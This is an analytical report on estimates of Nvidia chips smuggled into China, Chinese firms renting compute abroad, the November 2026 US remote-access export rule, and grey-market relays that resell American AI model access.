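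Epoch AI gives two different upper limits for that rate. Its main text has a 90% interval of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, while a note has 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The published results fit the 80% limit better. Epoch AI drew the number of vendors from a lognormal distribution and may well have done the same for the detection rate. If so, the median is the square root of the two limits multiplied together. That is 24.5% for 10% and 60%, which matches the note, but 28% for 10% and 80%. Dividing 153,000 by 28% gives about 540,000, very close to the published 530,000, whereas dividing by 24.5% gives 625,000. Epoch AI most likely widened the range and did not update the median or the note, though only the model's code could confirm this. The choice of upper limit mainly affects the low end of the estimate.

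The Megaspeed figure has become less certain since April. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia, after visiting more warehouses, said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. Nvidia has not said how many it found there. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers, which makes Nvidia's count hard to rely on. If Nvidia is right, the total at 25% detection falls from 612,000 to 434,000.

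For Super Micro, the evidence points towards the upper half of Epoch AI's range. The servers reportedly went to a firm in Bangkok, and Grunewald notes that they would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts, so it is hard to see where a little-known company could have run them.

### How much smuggling goes undetected

No one has directly measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI based its 25% estimate partly on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It thinks these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling is partly financial fraud. It also points out that detecting a shipment is easier than intercepting one. When investigators catch a company that has smuggled repeatedly, its invoices and messages can reveal years of earlier shipments.

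That is a sensible argument for a higher detection rate than customs seizures alone would suggest, but it is not precise enough to distinguish 15% from 40%. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), observes that China's long history of smuggling American technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. This is only weak evidence of a low detection rate, because an investigator or reporter can uncover a scheme without anyone being punished.

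At a detection rate of 25%, the simplified calculation leaves about 459,000 H100e of smuggling that nobody had made public by April 2026. That would take five more schemes the size of Super Micro's, on the same discounted count, or about 260 the size of Hao Global's, which involved 1,776 H100s. Five more of the largest kind seems like a lot, since each would have needed billions of dollars' worth of servers from a handful of manufacturers. Hundreds of smaller schemes are easier to believe, given how many dealers reporters found in China. Large schemes are probably much easier to detect than small ones, so applying a single rate to a list made up mostly of two huge cases could overstate the total.

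New cases have appeared since Epoch AI made its list. The Earthmade prosecution concerns shipments from 2023 and 2024 and, by the rough count in the previous section, about 8,500 GPUs. Epoch AI's estimate already allows for cases like this, because it assumes that most smuggling was still undetected. Adding these GPUs to the list and dividing by 25% again would wrongly raise the estimate by four times the number of GPUs in the case. A new case mostly reclassifies chips from undetected to detected, and should raise the total only if it is larger than expected.

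One report would pass that test if it is true. Two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, told The Information that she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Grunewald, who relays the report, says it is unclear how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases. That is more chips than Epoch AI's whole list contains. Dividing $7.5 billion by 240,000 gives $31,250 per chip, the same average price that Epoch AI's figures imply for Super Micro, so someone may have calculated the number of chips from the dollar total. Until documents support the report, it justifies little more than taking the upper half of the range seriously.

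### Multiplying vendors by sales

Epoch AI's other method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer.

For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, a range from an earlier CNAS study. For 2025 it widens this to between 20 and 200, because fewer reporters counted vendors that year and the market could have grown or shrunk. It assumes each vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, so the top of the range is almost 60 times the bottom. For the months in 2025 when the H20 was under the American ban, it raises the upper limit to 40,000 a year to include the dealer that sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months. That would be roughly 38,000 chips a year at the average price in the press report of those sales.

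A rough estimate for 2024 starts with the geometric midpoint of each range, about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips per vendor. Multiplying these gives 118,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers and brokers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves, so dividing by 82% gives a total of 144,000. The simulation should give a higher figure because a few very large vendors raise the average well above the midpoint.

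The resale method gives an estimate of about 700,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper limit is high because the model multiplies two uncertain inputs, the number of vendors and how much each one sells, so the total is very large if both are high.

The number of vendors comes from what reporters saw on marketplaces and in shops, and it could be too high or too low. Several sellers may advertise the same stock, or one dealer may supply another, so the model may count some chips twice. Sellers also have a motive to exaggerate their business to potential customers. But reporters would probably miss a broker who has a few large clients and doesn't need to advertise.

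The Financial Times's report of more than $1 billion in sales over three months is a firmer starting point because it doesn't depend on guessing the number of vendors. Epoch AI converts that sum to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. At that rate, sales for all of 2025 would have been about 176,000 H100e. This is well below Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000, although the newspaper's figure was a minimum.

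### Why the combined figure is above the midpoint

Epoch AI's combined estimate has a median of about 660,000. This is above 615,000, the midpoint between 530,000 and 700,000, even though Epoch AI gives the diversion method more weight, which might be expected to put the combined figure a little below the midpoint. The median is higher because Epoch AI took one random result from each method in each run of the simulation and averaged them.

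Both methods have a long tail of very high results, so averaging them can produce a median higher than that of either method alone. Suppose each method has three equally likely answers: 300,000, 500,000 and 1.2 million. Each method's median is 500,000, but the median of the averages of the nine possible pairs is 750,000. One high answer can pull a pair's average well above 500,000, while a low answer can pull it down only slightly.

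Averaging also narrows the range, since the two methods rarely give extreme estimates in the same run. The combined lower limit of 290,000 is higher than that of either method. This would be reasonable if the methods had separate errors that tended to cancel out, but they share some evidence. Five cases appear on both the diversion and resale lists, and Epoch AI says the chips the Financial Times found on sale may include some of the Super Micro servers.

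A more cautious way to combine the two estimates would be to treat each as a possible answer and pick one at random in each run. If both are roughly lognormal and the diversion estimate is picked 60% of the time, the median is just under 600,000 and the 90% interval runs from about 190,000 to 1.9 million. That range better reflects how little anyone knows. It also casts doubt on Epoch AI's statement that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000, because the diversion method alone leaves a 5% chance that it is below 180,000.

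### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

CNAS estimated smuggling only for 2024, with a median of about 140,000 chips. Its announcement of the study, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk added its own estimate of 312,000 H100e for 2025, which brought the cumulative total to 452,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of about 194,000 to 1.3 million.

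Epoch AI's comparison puts all three into the same units. The ranges are 90% intervals.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| 2024, H100e | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025, chips | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| 2025, H100e | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |

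The 2024 estimates differ mainly in the types of chip they assume. CNAS assumed that about two thirds of the smuggled chips were from the H100 and H200 generation and the rest were mostly older A100s, each worth less than a third of an H100. Epoch AI put the newer generation at about 83%. CNAS's range is also much wider because it drew a single average sales figure for all vendors, so one high or low draw shifted the estimate for the entire market. Epoch AI let vendors vary separately around a shared market trend, which evens out some of the extremes.

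Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates for 2025 differ more in the number of chips than in the type. Epoch AI estimates 30% more chips, with about 19% more computing power per chip on average because it assumes that roughly half were B200s or B300s. There is decent evidence for that assumption, as the Financial Times found the B200 widely available and prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants were diverting it from April 2025.

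ChinaTalk's cumulative figure also contains a small conversion error. It counts CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, although a third of them were assumed to be weaker. With Epoch AI's conversion of 103,000 H100e, the total would be about 415,000. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, which could be Epoch AI's 466,000 chips or ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e mislabelled as chips.

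The three estimates are not independent, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk used CNAS's result for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled its resale method on CNAS's, so all three rely on the same press counts of Chinese vendors. The estimates are also sensitive to single cases. The Super Micro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

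### Malaysia's missing server exports

Trade records offer a check that does not depend on counting vendors or guessing a detection rate. When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysia should record an export and China an import. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Epoch AI, September 2026), Juniewicz argues that smuggling could account for the difference.

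False export declarations are the likely cause of this gap. An exporter in Malaysia has to hide the servers from officials who might ask about American licences, and since 2025 Malaysia has required its own permit for shipping AI chips of American origin. An importer in China has less reason to hide them, so the same servers could be declared as "components" when they leave Malaysia and as servers when they arrive in China.

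Malaysian customs have caught shipments like that. In June 2026 they stopped 72 servers worth $13 million, declared as computer components, at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026), an AI-generated summary. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar case in October, with servers declared as electric components. Both shipments were bound for another Asian country that the authorities did not name. At the end of November the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that a server with banned chips found in Shanghai had originally gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

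Innocent explanations could also account for much of the difference. China generally records imports by the country where the goods were made, whereas an exporting country records where it believes they are going. If a factory in Malaysia sells ordinary servers to a trader in Hong Kong, who sells them on to Shanghai, China may count an import from Malaysia while Malaysia counts an export to Hong Kong. The two customs services may also differ in how they classify the same machine or treat goods in free-trade zones. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and goods shipped in December may arrive in January, but these two effects are far too small to explain the difference between $0.6 billion and $3.8 billion.

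Prices would help tell the explanations apart. An ordinary server costs a small fraction of the roughly $281,000 that Earthmade's owner allegedly paid for each of his. If China recorded a few thousand very expensive machines, smuggling is the better explanation, whereas a huge number of cheap ones would probably mean ordinary trade. It would also suggest smuggling if the gap had opened only after the United States tightened its rules.

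If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers, it would be about 102,000 GPUs at the average price Epoch AI's figures imply for Super Micro, or 64,000 at the grey-market price of about $50,000. If half of them were B200s, that would be roughly 110,000 to 180,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 is several times larger, but it covers every route, and the Malaysian gap would miss any server that a smuggler declared as something else on both sides of the trade. The trade data are therefore consistent with the median but don't confirm it. They are evidence against the lowest estimates, because if most of the gap is smuggling, a total of 150,000 H100e would leave little or nothing for other routes.

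These chips should not be added to the total. Some may be the same ones that prosecutors and reporters have already traced, because much of Megaspeed's hardware was in Malaysia.

A narrower search of trade records can find very little by comparison. C4ADS traced $13.4 million of shipments, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. Even if nine tenths of the gap has an innocent explanation, the remaining $320 million is 24 times what C4ADS found.

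### What is known about 2026

The CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates all stop at the end of 2025 or earlier. Epoch AI declined to predict whether smuggling would rise or fall in 2026. The United States had loosened its chip export controls, at least on paper, reducing the incentive to smuggle, and investigators had disrupted several large operations.

Few chips have entered China under the looser rules so far. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had reached the mainland by November 2026. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so this is about 40,000 H100e, or a twelfth of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during 2025. Chinese buyers therefore still had a strong reason to use the grey market, and the Malaysian seizures in June and October suggest that smugglers were still trying to supply it.

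If smuggling continued at Epoch AI's estimated 2025 rate, the cumulative total would reach about 1.1 million H100e by the end of 2026. At half that rate, it would reach about 900,000. Both figures are at least as uncertain as the 2025 estimate, and there is little evidence for choosing between them. The new American licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and other transit countries came too late in the year to change either figure much.

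## Counting the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad

A Chinese company can use Nvidia's best chips without bringing them into China by renting them from a data centre in, say, Malaysia or Japan, where the operator buys and runs the servers. The company's engineers log in from China, upload their data and code, start the job and copy the results back. The smuggling estimates leave these chips out because they stay abroad.

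By early 2026, renting probably gave Chinese firms more compute than smuggling did. ChinaTalk estimates that they had remote access to about 1.03 million H100e, while Epoch AI estimates 660,000 H100e for smuggled chips. Renters also avoid most of the practical trouble with smuggled hardware, since the machines can arrive in matching batches and Nvidia will service them. But the operator can cut a customer off, and a government can force it to.

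### The known deals

Some Chinese companies have whole clusters built for them abroad. Others rent from hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) or neoclouds (newer firms that rent out AI chips).

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the most important customer in the public record. Its cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, is the biggest variable in ChinaTalk's estimate. The Wall Street Journal has reported on a ByteDance project with Nvidia through the cloud company Aolani. ByteDance and Alibaba have used Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres to train their latest language models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank.

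A deal in Japan has clearer numbers. In December 2025 Tencent, the owner of WeChat, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, equivalent to about 37,500 H100e at 2.5 per chip. That is $80,000 for each B200, or about $1.83 per hour if the contract runs for five years. A smuggled GPU costs about $50,000 including its share of the server, but the buyer then has to pay for power, a building and repairs.

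Carnegie expects much of the new capacity in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand to serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years. It also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that have sought restricted American technology through foreign cloud services, though some may not have got it.

Most of these deals were treated as lawful because the chips went to the data centre's owner. The Chinese customer received only the results of computation, which BIS had long regarded as outside the export rules. The seller needed no licence if the owner was not Chinese and exports of the chips to its country did not require one. Since November 2023, however, exporters have needed a licence to supply a data centre with a Chinese parent company.

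### How many chips Chinese firms rent

ChinaTalk ran a Monte Carlo simulation, as it had for smuggling. It gave each known cluster a range of possible sizes, with a narrow range for a few sites with confirmed GPU counts, such as one used by the Chinese company INF Tech. It added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and other reports. Finally, it applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. The median estimate was 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

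That range looks too narrow. Its high end is three times its low end, while the high end of ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips is seven times the low end. Yet ChinaTalk calls remote access "the mother of all uncertainties" and says that neocloud rentals are the part it understands least. It asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would tell it. BIS also gave no figure for the size of the problem when it announced its new rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

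A much wider range, from 670,000 to about 9 million H100e, comes from King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* The lower figure is what Chinese companies rent according to press reports and company statements. King reached the upper one by starting with all the chips sold and removing those that nobody could rent:

- The leading chip designers sold about 20 million H100e from 2022 to the end of 2025.
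- Without sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, about 16 million remain.
- American frontier laboratories use about 5 million of those, which leaves 11 million.
- A closer look at the smaller buyers, whom Epoch AI's sales data group together as "Other", brings the total down to about 9 million.

Chinese firms would have to rent every available chip in the world to reach 9 million, so this is a ceiling rather than an estimate. Even this ceiling may be too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* notes that hyperscalers rent out only part of their computing power, and they may keep other chips for search or advertising. King herself thinks the true figure is probably around 670,000, if the reports are accurate.

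The main disagreement is therefore about how much renting goes unreported. If King's 670,000 is everything reporters have found and ChinaTalk's median is right, reporters have found about 65% of the renting. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found only about 25% of smuggling. The table shows how much the assumed share matters.

| Share of renting that reporters have found | Total rented, H100e | Share of the 9 million available |
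|---|---|---|
| 100% | 670,000 | 7% |
| 65% | 1,030,000 | 11% |
| 50% | 1,340,000 | 15% |
| 25% | 2,680,000 | 30% |

The share that can be found is probably higher for rented chips than for smuggled ones, because a cluster of 15,000 GPUs needs a large building and a power contract, and until November 2026 the companies involved had little legal reason to hide it. Small rentals are much harder to find. A Chinese start-up that hires 200 GPUs from a neocloud for three months may leave no public trace, and there could be many such customers. A total of 1 million to 1.5 million seems more likely to me than either end of the table's range, but the evidence for that is thin.

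ChinaTalk's second study provides a partial check. It estimated China's computing power from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk puts the chips inside China, whether imported, smuggled or made there, at about 1.82 million H100e, which leaves 980,000 for rentals. But this remainder is sensitive to errors in the other figures. It would fall to about 780,000 with Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling, or to about 700,000 if the total were 10% lower. ChinaTalk also acknowledges that the study involved a lot of guesswork.

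Both estimates may also mix chips in use with chips that customers have only ordered. King writes of computing power that China "is renting, or will be renting" in Malaysia. A customer who signed a contract in 2025 for a building that opens in 2027 would not get access until then, and the new American rule may prevent that access.

Chips shipped to Malaysia may not have stayed there. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, finds more GPUs leaving the countries that make them than it can locate in data centres outside China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) adds that the servers in Malaysian and Indonesian trade with China are worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary servers. That average rose sharply in 2026, so it is better evidence of smuggling in that year than of what caused the trade gap in 2024 and 2025. Counting all the GPUs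 shipped to Malaysia as available to rent would count some smuggled chips twice.

### Can Chinese firms train large models at a distance?

Latency, the delay as data travels over a network, doesn't prevent Chinese companies from using the chips they rent abroad for large training runs, at least when the whole run takes place in one data centre. ChinaTalk argues that it probably does, but a reader disagreed in a comment under the article and said that rules on sending Chinese users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

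The distance between Beijing and Johor makes no difference to a training job that lasts for weeks. The engineers in China only send instructions and watch the progress, and a signal in optical fibre needs at least 45 milliseconds for the round trip. Even small delays between the chips training the model would waste time, because they exchange results constantly, but those exchanges happen inside the building.

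Moving the files isn't a serious problem either. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry in about 13 hours. Sending back the finished weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take under half an hour.

Distance does matter if a company wants to split one training run between several sites, because the chips themselves then have to wait for data from another city or country. ChinaTalk's million H100e are spread over many places, so no company could use them all as one cluster. But the original claim was much stronger, and Carnegie's report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest models in South-East Asia is direct evidence against it.

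Chinese companies need a government security assessment before they export "important data" or the personal information of very large numbers of people. Much of the text used to train a language model comes from public websites, books and code, so it causes less difficulty. Companies also want records of conversations with Chinese users to improve a model after its initial training, and these are more sensitive. The law also makes it awkward to serve users in China from a data centre in Malaysia, because every question may contain personal information. It is therefore a greater obstacle than latency, but mainly for these two uses, and it doesn't rule out a large training run on public text.

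### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has restricted large rentals since 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it is already in force while the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written.

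A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS expects suppliers to look into who owns and controls the data centre's customers, and will decide licence applications case by case.

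The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Thailand buys GPUs for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator may then need a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule still covers American chips built into a foreign-made server, however small their share of the server's value.

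The licence requirement starts above a total of 12 million TPP. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, giving it a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832). Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) used almost the same conversion for an earlier rule, treating 790 million TPP as roughly 50,000 H100s. Each B200 counts as 2.5 H100e, so the threshold is about 300 B200s, or 38 servers.

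For a large AI company, 750 H100s is very little. Tencent's 15,000 B200s have about 50 times as much computing power, and the cluster Meta used for Llama 3 has more than 20 times as much. But 750 H100s are enough to adapt an existing model, run experiments or serve a good number of users.

An operator can't avoid the threshold just by splitting a cluster across buildings. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. A customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. This would work for inference but not for one big training run, because the sites couldn't work closely together. Replacing Tencent's deal this way would take about 50 operators.

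Whether the limit applies to each customer or to all customers combined matters a lot for neoclouds. BIS writes of computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes the threshold in terms of "companies". An operator that rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese customers is below the limit under BIS's wording but above it under Morrison Foerster's. Morrison Foerster advises operators to comment on how BIS adds up the total.

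The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products shown in an online shop or the videos in a social media feed. BIS thinks they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, whose main products depend on recommendations. Compliance will be hard to check, because GPUs that rank videos could also train a language model at other times. An operator would need to know what its customer's programs do.

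**Existing rentals.** Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". That threat is weaker for operators that don't need more American chips, though they would still need parts and servicing. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that some shipments already on their way on 19 November may still arrive under the old rules until 21 December.

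Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who rents them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt as long as the exporter files monthly reports.

The exemption covers only the requirement for these five countries. An American company can still import chips without a licence if it opens a data centre in Johor for its own use. But if it wants to rent 1,000 H100s there to ByteDance for a language model, the data centre rule applies to it as it would to any other company.

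BIS also warns that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It might restrict imports from those countries, require more licences for chips or put the companies involved on the Entity List.

**Chip factories.** The last major change concerns chips that Chinese and some other firms design themselves and have made abroad. Factories and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and therefore controlled, unless they can show otherwise. The new rule leaves them fewer ways to do so. This has little to do with renting, but a company that loses its rented chips will find it harder to order its own from a foreign factory.

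The rule leaves a large gap inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may lawfully build a data centre there and use it from abroad. The rule controls exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not apply when an American supplier delivers a server to a building in Texas.

### Does selling access to a model count?

In a sense, a company that sells API access to a model also lets its customers use its chips. If BIS treated that as supplying computing power, the rule could cover American AI models as well as rented hardware.

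The wording could be read to cover someone who sends millions of questions to a model each day, since they indirectly use a lot of chips. It refers to "direct or indirect access" to computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company, and BIS mentions running advanced models as well as training them.

Ordinary API sales probably still fall outside the rule. BIS's summary doesn't mention APIs, and the rule's main stated aim is to stop Chinese companies from using American chips to train advanced models. An API customer only sends and receives text, and has no control over what else the chips do. BIS's traditional view of software on American servers also supports this reading. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the new rule narrows BIS's earlier position on remote access without entirely overturning it.

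Two points support this reading. Chips sent to a US data centre never leave the country, so the control wouldn't normally apply to an API that runs there. And the threshold would matter only if a customer used more than 758 H100s' worth of computing power.

A harder case is a cloud company in Singapore that sets aside 1,000 H100s to run a Chinese customer's own model, which the customer reaches only through an API. This is an ordinary rental with a different interface, and I expect BIS would treat it as one, though it hasn't settled which arrangements count as rentals.

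### Were the earlier rentals legal?

The November rule reopened the question of whether the old controls barred data centres from renting chips to Chinese customers, which most lawyers and companies had considered settled. BIS makes several claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese customers, and Morrison Foerster calls these claims "contestable". Wiley Rein thinks the old controls did not bar such rentals.

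BIS describes the older law as already requiring a licence to export advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China, which gives it one possible argument. If "for" covers a data centre built for a Chinese customer but owned by someone else, some of the biggest clusters in Malaysia may have needed licences all along. A neocloud that rented spare GPUs to a Chinese company by the hour would be much safer.

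BIS weakens this argument in its own explanation of the new control, which it calls "a logical extension of existing controls". There would be little to extend if the old rules had already covered these rentals. The opinions of 2009 and 2014 also gave companies good reason to think they were acting lawfully. A court might still distinguish a general cloud service from a cluster that an operator ordered for one Chinese customer, but no court has yet ruled on this.

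The dispute affects operators more than the estimates. An operator that applies for a licence by February has to tell BIS about its Chinese customers, and BIS may consider some of those contracts unlawful from the start.

### How companies and Beijing reacted

Chinese companies expected the restrictions. On 12 November Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to reserve more capacity abroad and that smaller laboratories were considering the same in South-East Asia. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) explains that the companies feared the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive would help to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on the same subject that had already passed the House of Representatives. BIS issued its rule on 16 November, without waiting for the bill.

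China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if Washington acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

Chip sellers went further than the rule required. Nvidia had already said that it would not sell to cloud companies that rented more than half their GPUs to Chinese firms. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that, after the rule, sellers told neoclouds they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese customers. A rental of 100 H100s needs no licence under the new control on data centres, but a seller may worry about learning later that the customer had rented 700 more.

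Nvidia also reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and banks put loans for some projects on hold. Thousands of B300s came up for sale, many originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers. B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in a month. That fits a sudden loss of Chinese demand, though such a small fall also suggests other customers were ready to take much of the capacity.

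AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. At the price of Tencent's deal, that would pay for about 157,000 B200s, or roughly 390,000 H100e. This is only a rough guide to the contracts' size, since their terms may have been different. Much of the business was probably for future capacity, so the amount shouldn't simply be subtracted from ChinaTalk's estimate of a million.

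SemiAnalysis opposed restrictions of this kind before BIS issued the rule. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that renting earns money for American companies, lets the United States see what Chinese laboratories are doing, and lets it cut them off almost immediately. The last point is strong, since Washington can't switch off a smuggled chip in Shenzhen. The point about seeing what laboratories are doing is weaker in practice because, as far as King knows, cloud companies don't tell the US government how much they rent to Chinese customers, if they keep track of it at all.

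SemiAnalysis now thinks Chinese labs may move their training to China and run more of their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The threshold encourages this because inference, unlike a large training run, can be split across many small sites. The shift would best suit companies with many users outside China, because Chinese data law matters less for them. It would also increase demand for powerful chips inside China, and therefore for smuggled ones.

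## Explaining how resold accounts can cost a tenth of the official price

When Qian investigated the relay services that sell access to American models in May 2026, they usually charged 1 yuan for tokens that cost $1 through the official API. That is about 15% of the official price, using the late October exchange rate of about 6.67 yuan to the dollar implied by conversions in 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026).

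At least one relay still charged 15% of the official price in October. Anthropic's API price for Claude Fable 5.1 is $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. 钛媒体's *倒卖Token暴利终结，AI中转站还剩几种活法？* describes a relay that offered a model of the same name for $1.50 and $7.50.

Some sellers charge much less. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) lists the ten cheapest of 49 relays, whose median discounts range from 94% to 98%. One package offered $3,333 worth of Claude use for 425 yuan, or about $64. Lenhard describes this as 13 cents of use per dollar spent, but the price works out to 0.13 yuan per dollar of use, about 2% of the official price.

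A tenth of the official price is therefore somewhere in the middle of what resellers charge. Schmalbach points out in *How China's Shadow AI API Market Works* that small discounts can have ordinary causes, such as volume pricing or promotional credits, but very large ones need a different source of supply.

### From account merchants to customers

Most people in this trade run only one or two parts of it. According to Qian, account merchants register or buy accounts in bulk, while other suppliers provide payment cards, foreign phone numbers or help with identity checks. 안 (2026) writes that some of the cards run on a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. That column, *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, draws on Qian and on a report by The Information.

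Other operators combine these accounts into an account pool, and a relay service spreads its customers' requests across the pool. Lenhard describes pools as wholesalers and relays as their shops, with a Chinese-language website, billing and customer support, though many operators run both. Some relays also sell to secondary resellers, who repackage the access for individuals on marketplaces such as Taobao. Agents who bring in customers typically keep 20% to 40% of the sale, according to Tech星球's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*.

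The customers include students, professors, hobbyists and independent programmers. Companies send internal work through relays too, and software makers build the access into their own products. Relays appeal to start-ups and professionals because they are more reliable than a personal account that Anthropic may close, according to WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. Large Chinese technology companies also get round Anthropic's restrictions, according to Osawa in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, and some AI laboratories use relays to collect training data.

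Some buyers want a whole account instead, and they may pay more than the official price. 钛媒体 found a seller who charged 150 yuan a month, about $22, for an older Claude account with a Pro subscription. 智东西 gives the plan's official price as $17. The seller guaranteed the first login but not that the account would keep working. Such buyers are paying to get past Anthropic's restrictions, while relay customers usually get a discount as well.

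### How a request passes through an account pool

A relay's customer pays in yuan and connects a coding tool or other program to the relay instead of to Anthropic. The relay forwards each request through an account in its pool that still has some allowance left, returns Anthropic's answer, and deducts the price from the customer's balance. If Anthropic has limited or closed one account, the relay uses another, and the customer may not notice.

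Switching accounts can make the service more expensive than it looks. A coding assistant sends much of the same code with every request, and AI companies charge very little for text that their servers have recently processed and stored. Qian explains that relays lose this saving when they move a customer to another account, because the AI company charges the new account full price for the same text. Suppose a session would cost $1 officially with the saving and $3 without it. A relay customer who pays 15% of the official price per token but loses the saving would pay 45 cents, which is 55% less than the official cost rather than 85% less.

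Closing one relay's accounts does little to disrupt the rest of the trade. The account merchants can supply another relay, and its customers can move to it. Qian estimates that a replacement can be running within hours. 안 reports that separate businesses specialise in replacing banned accounts within 24 hours.

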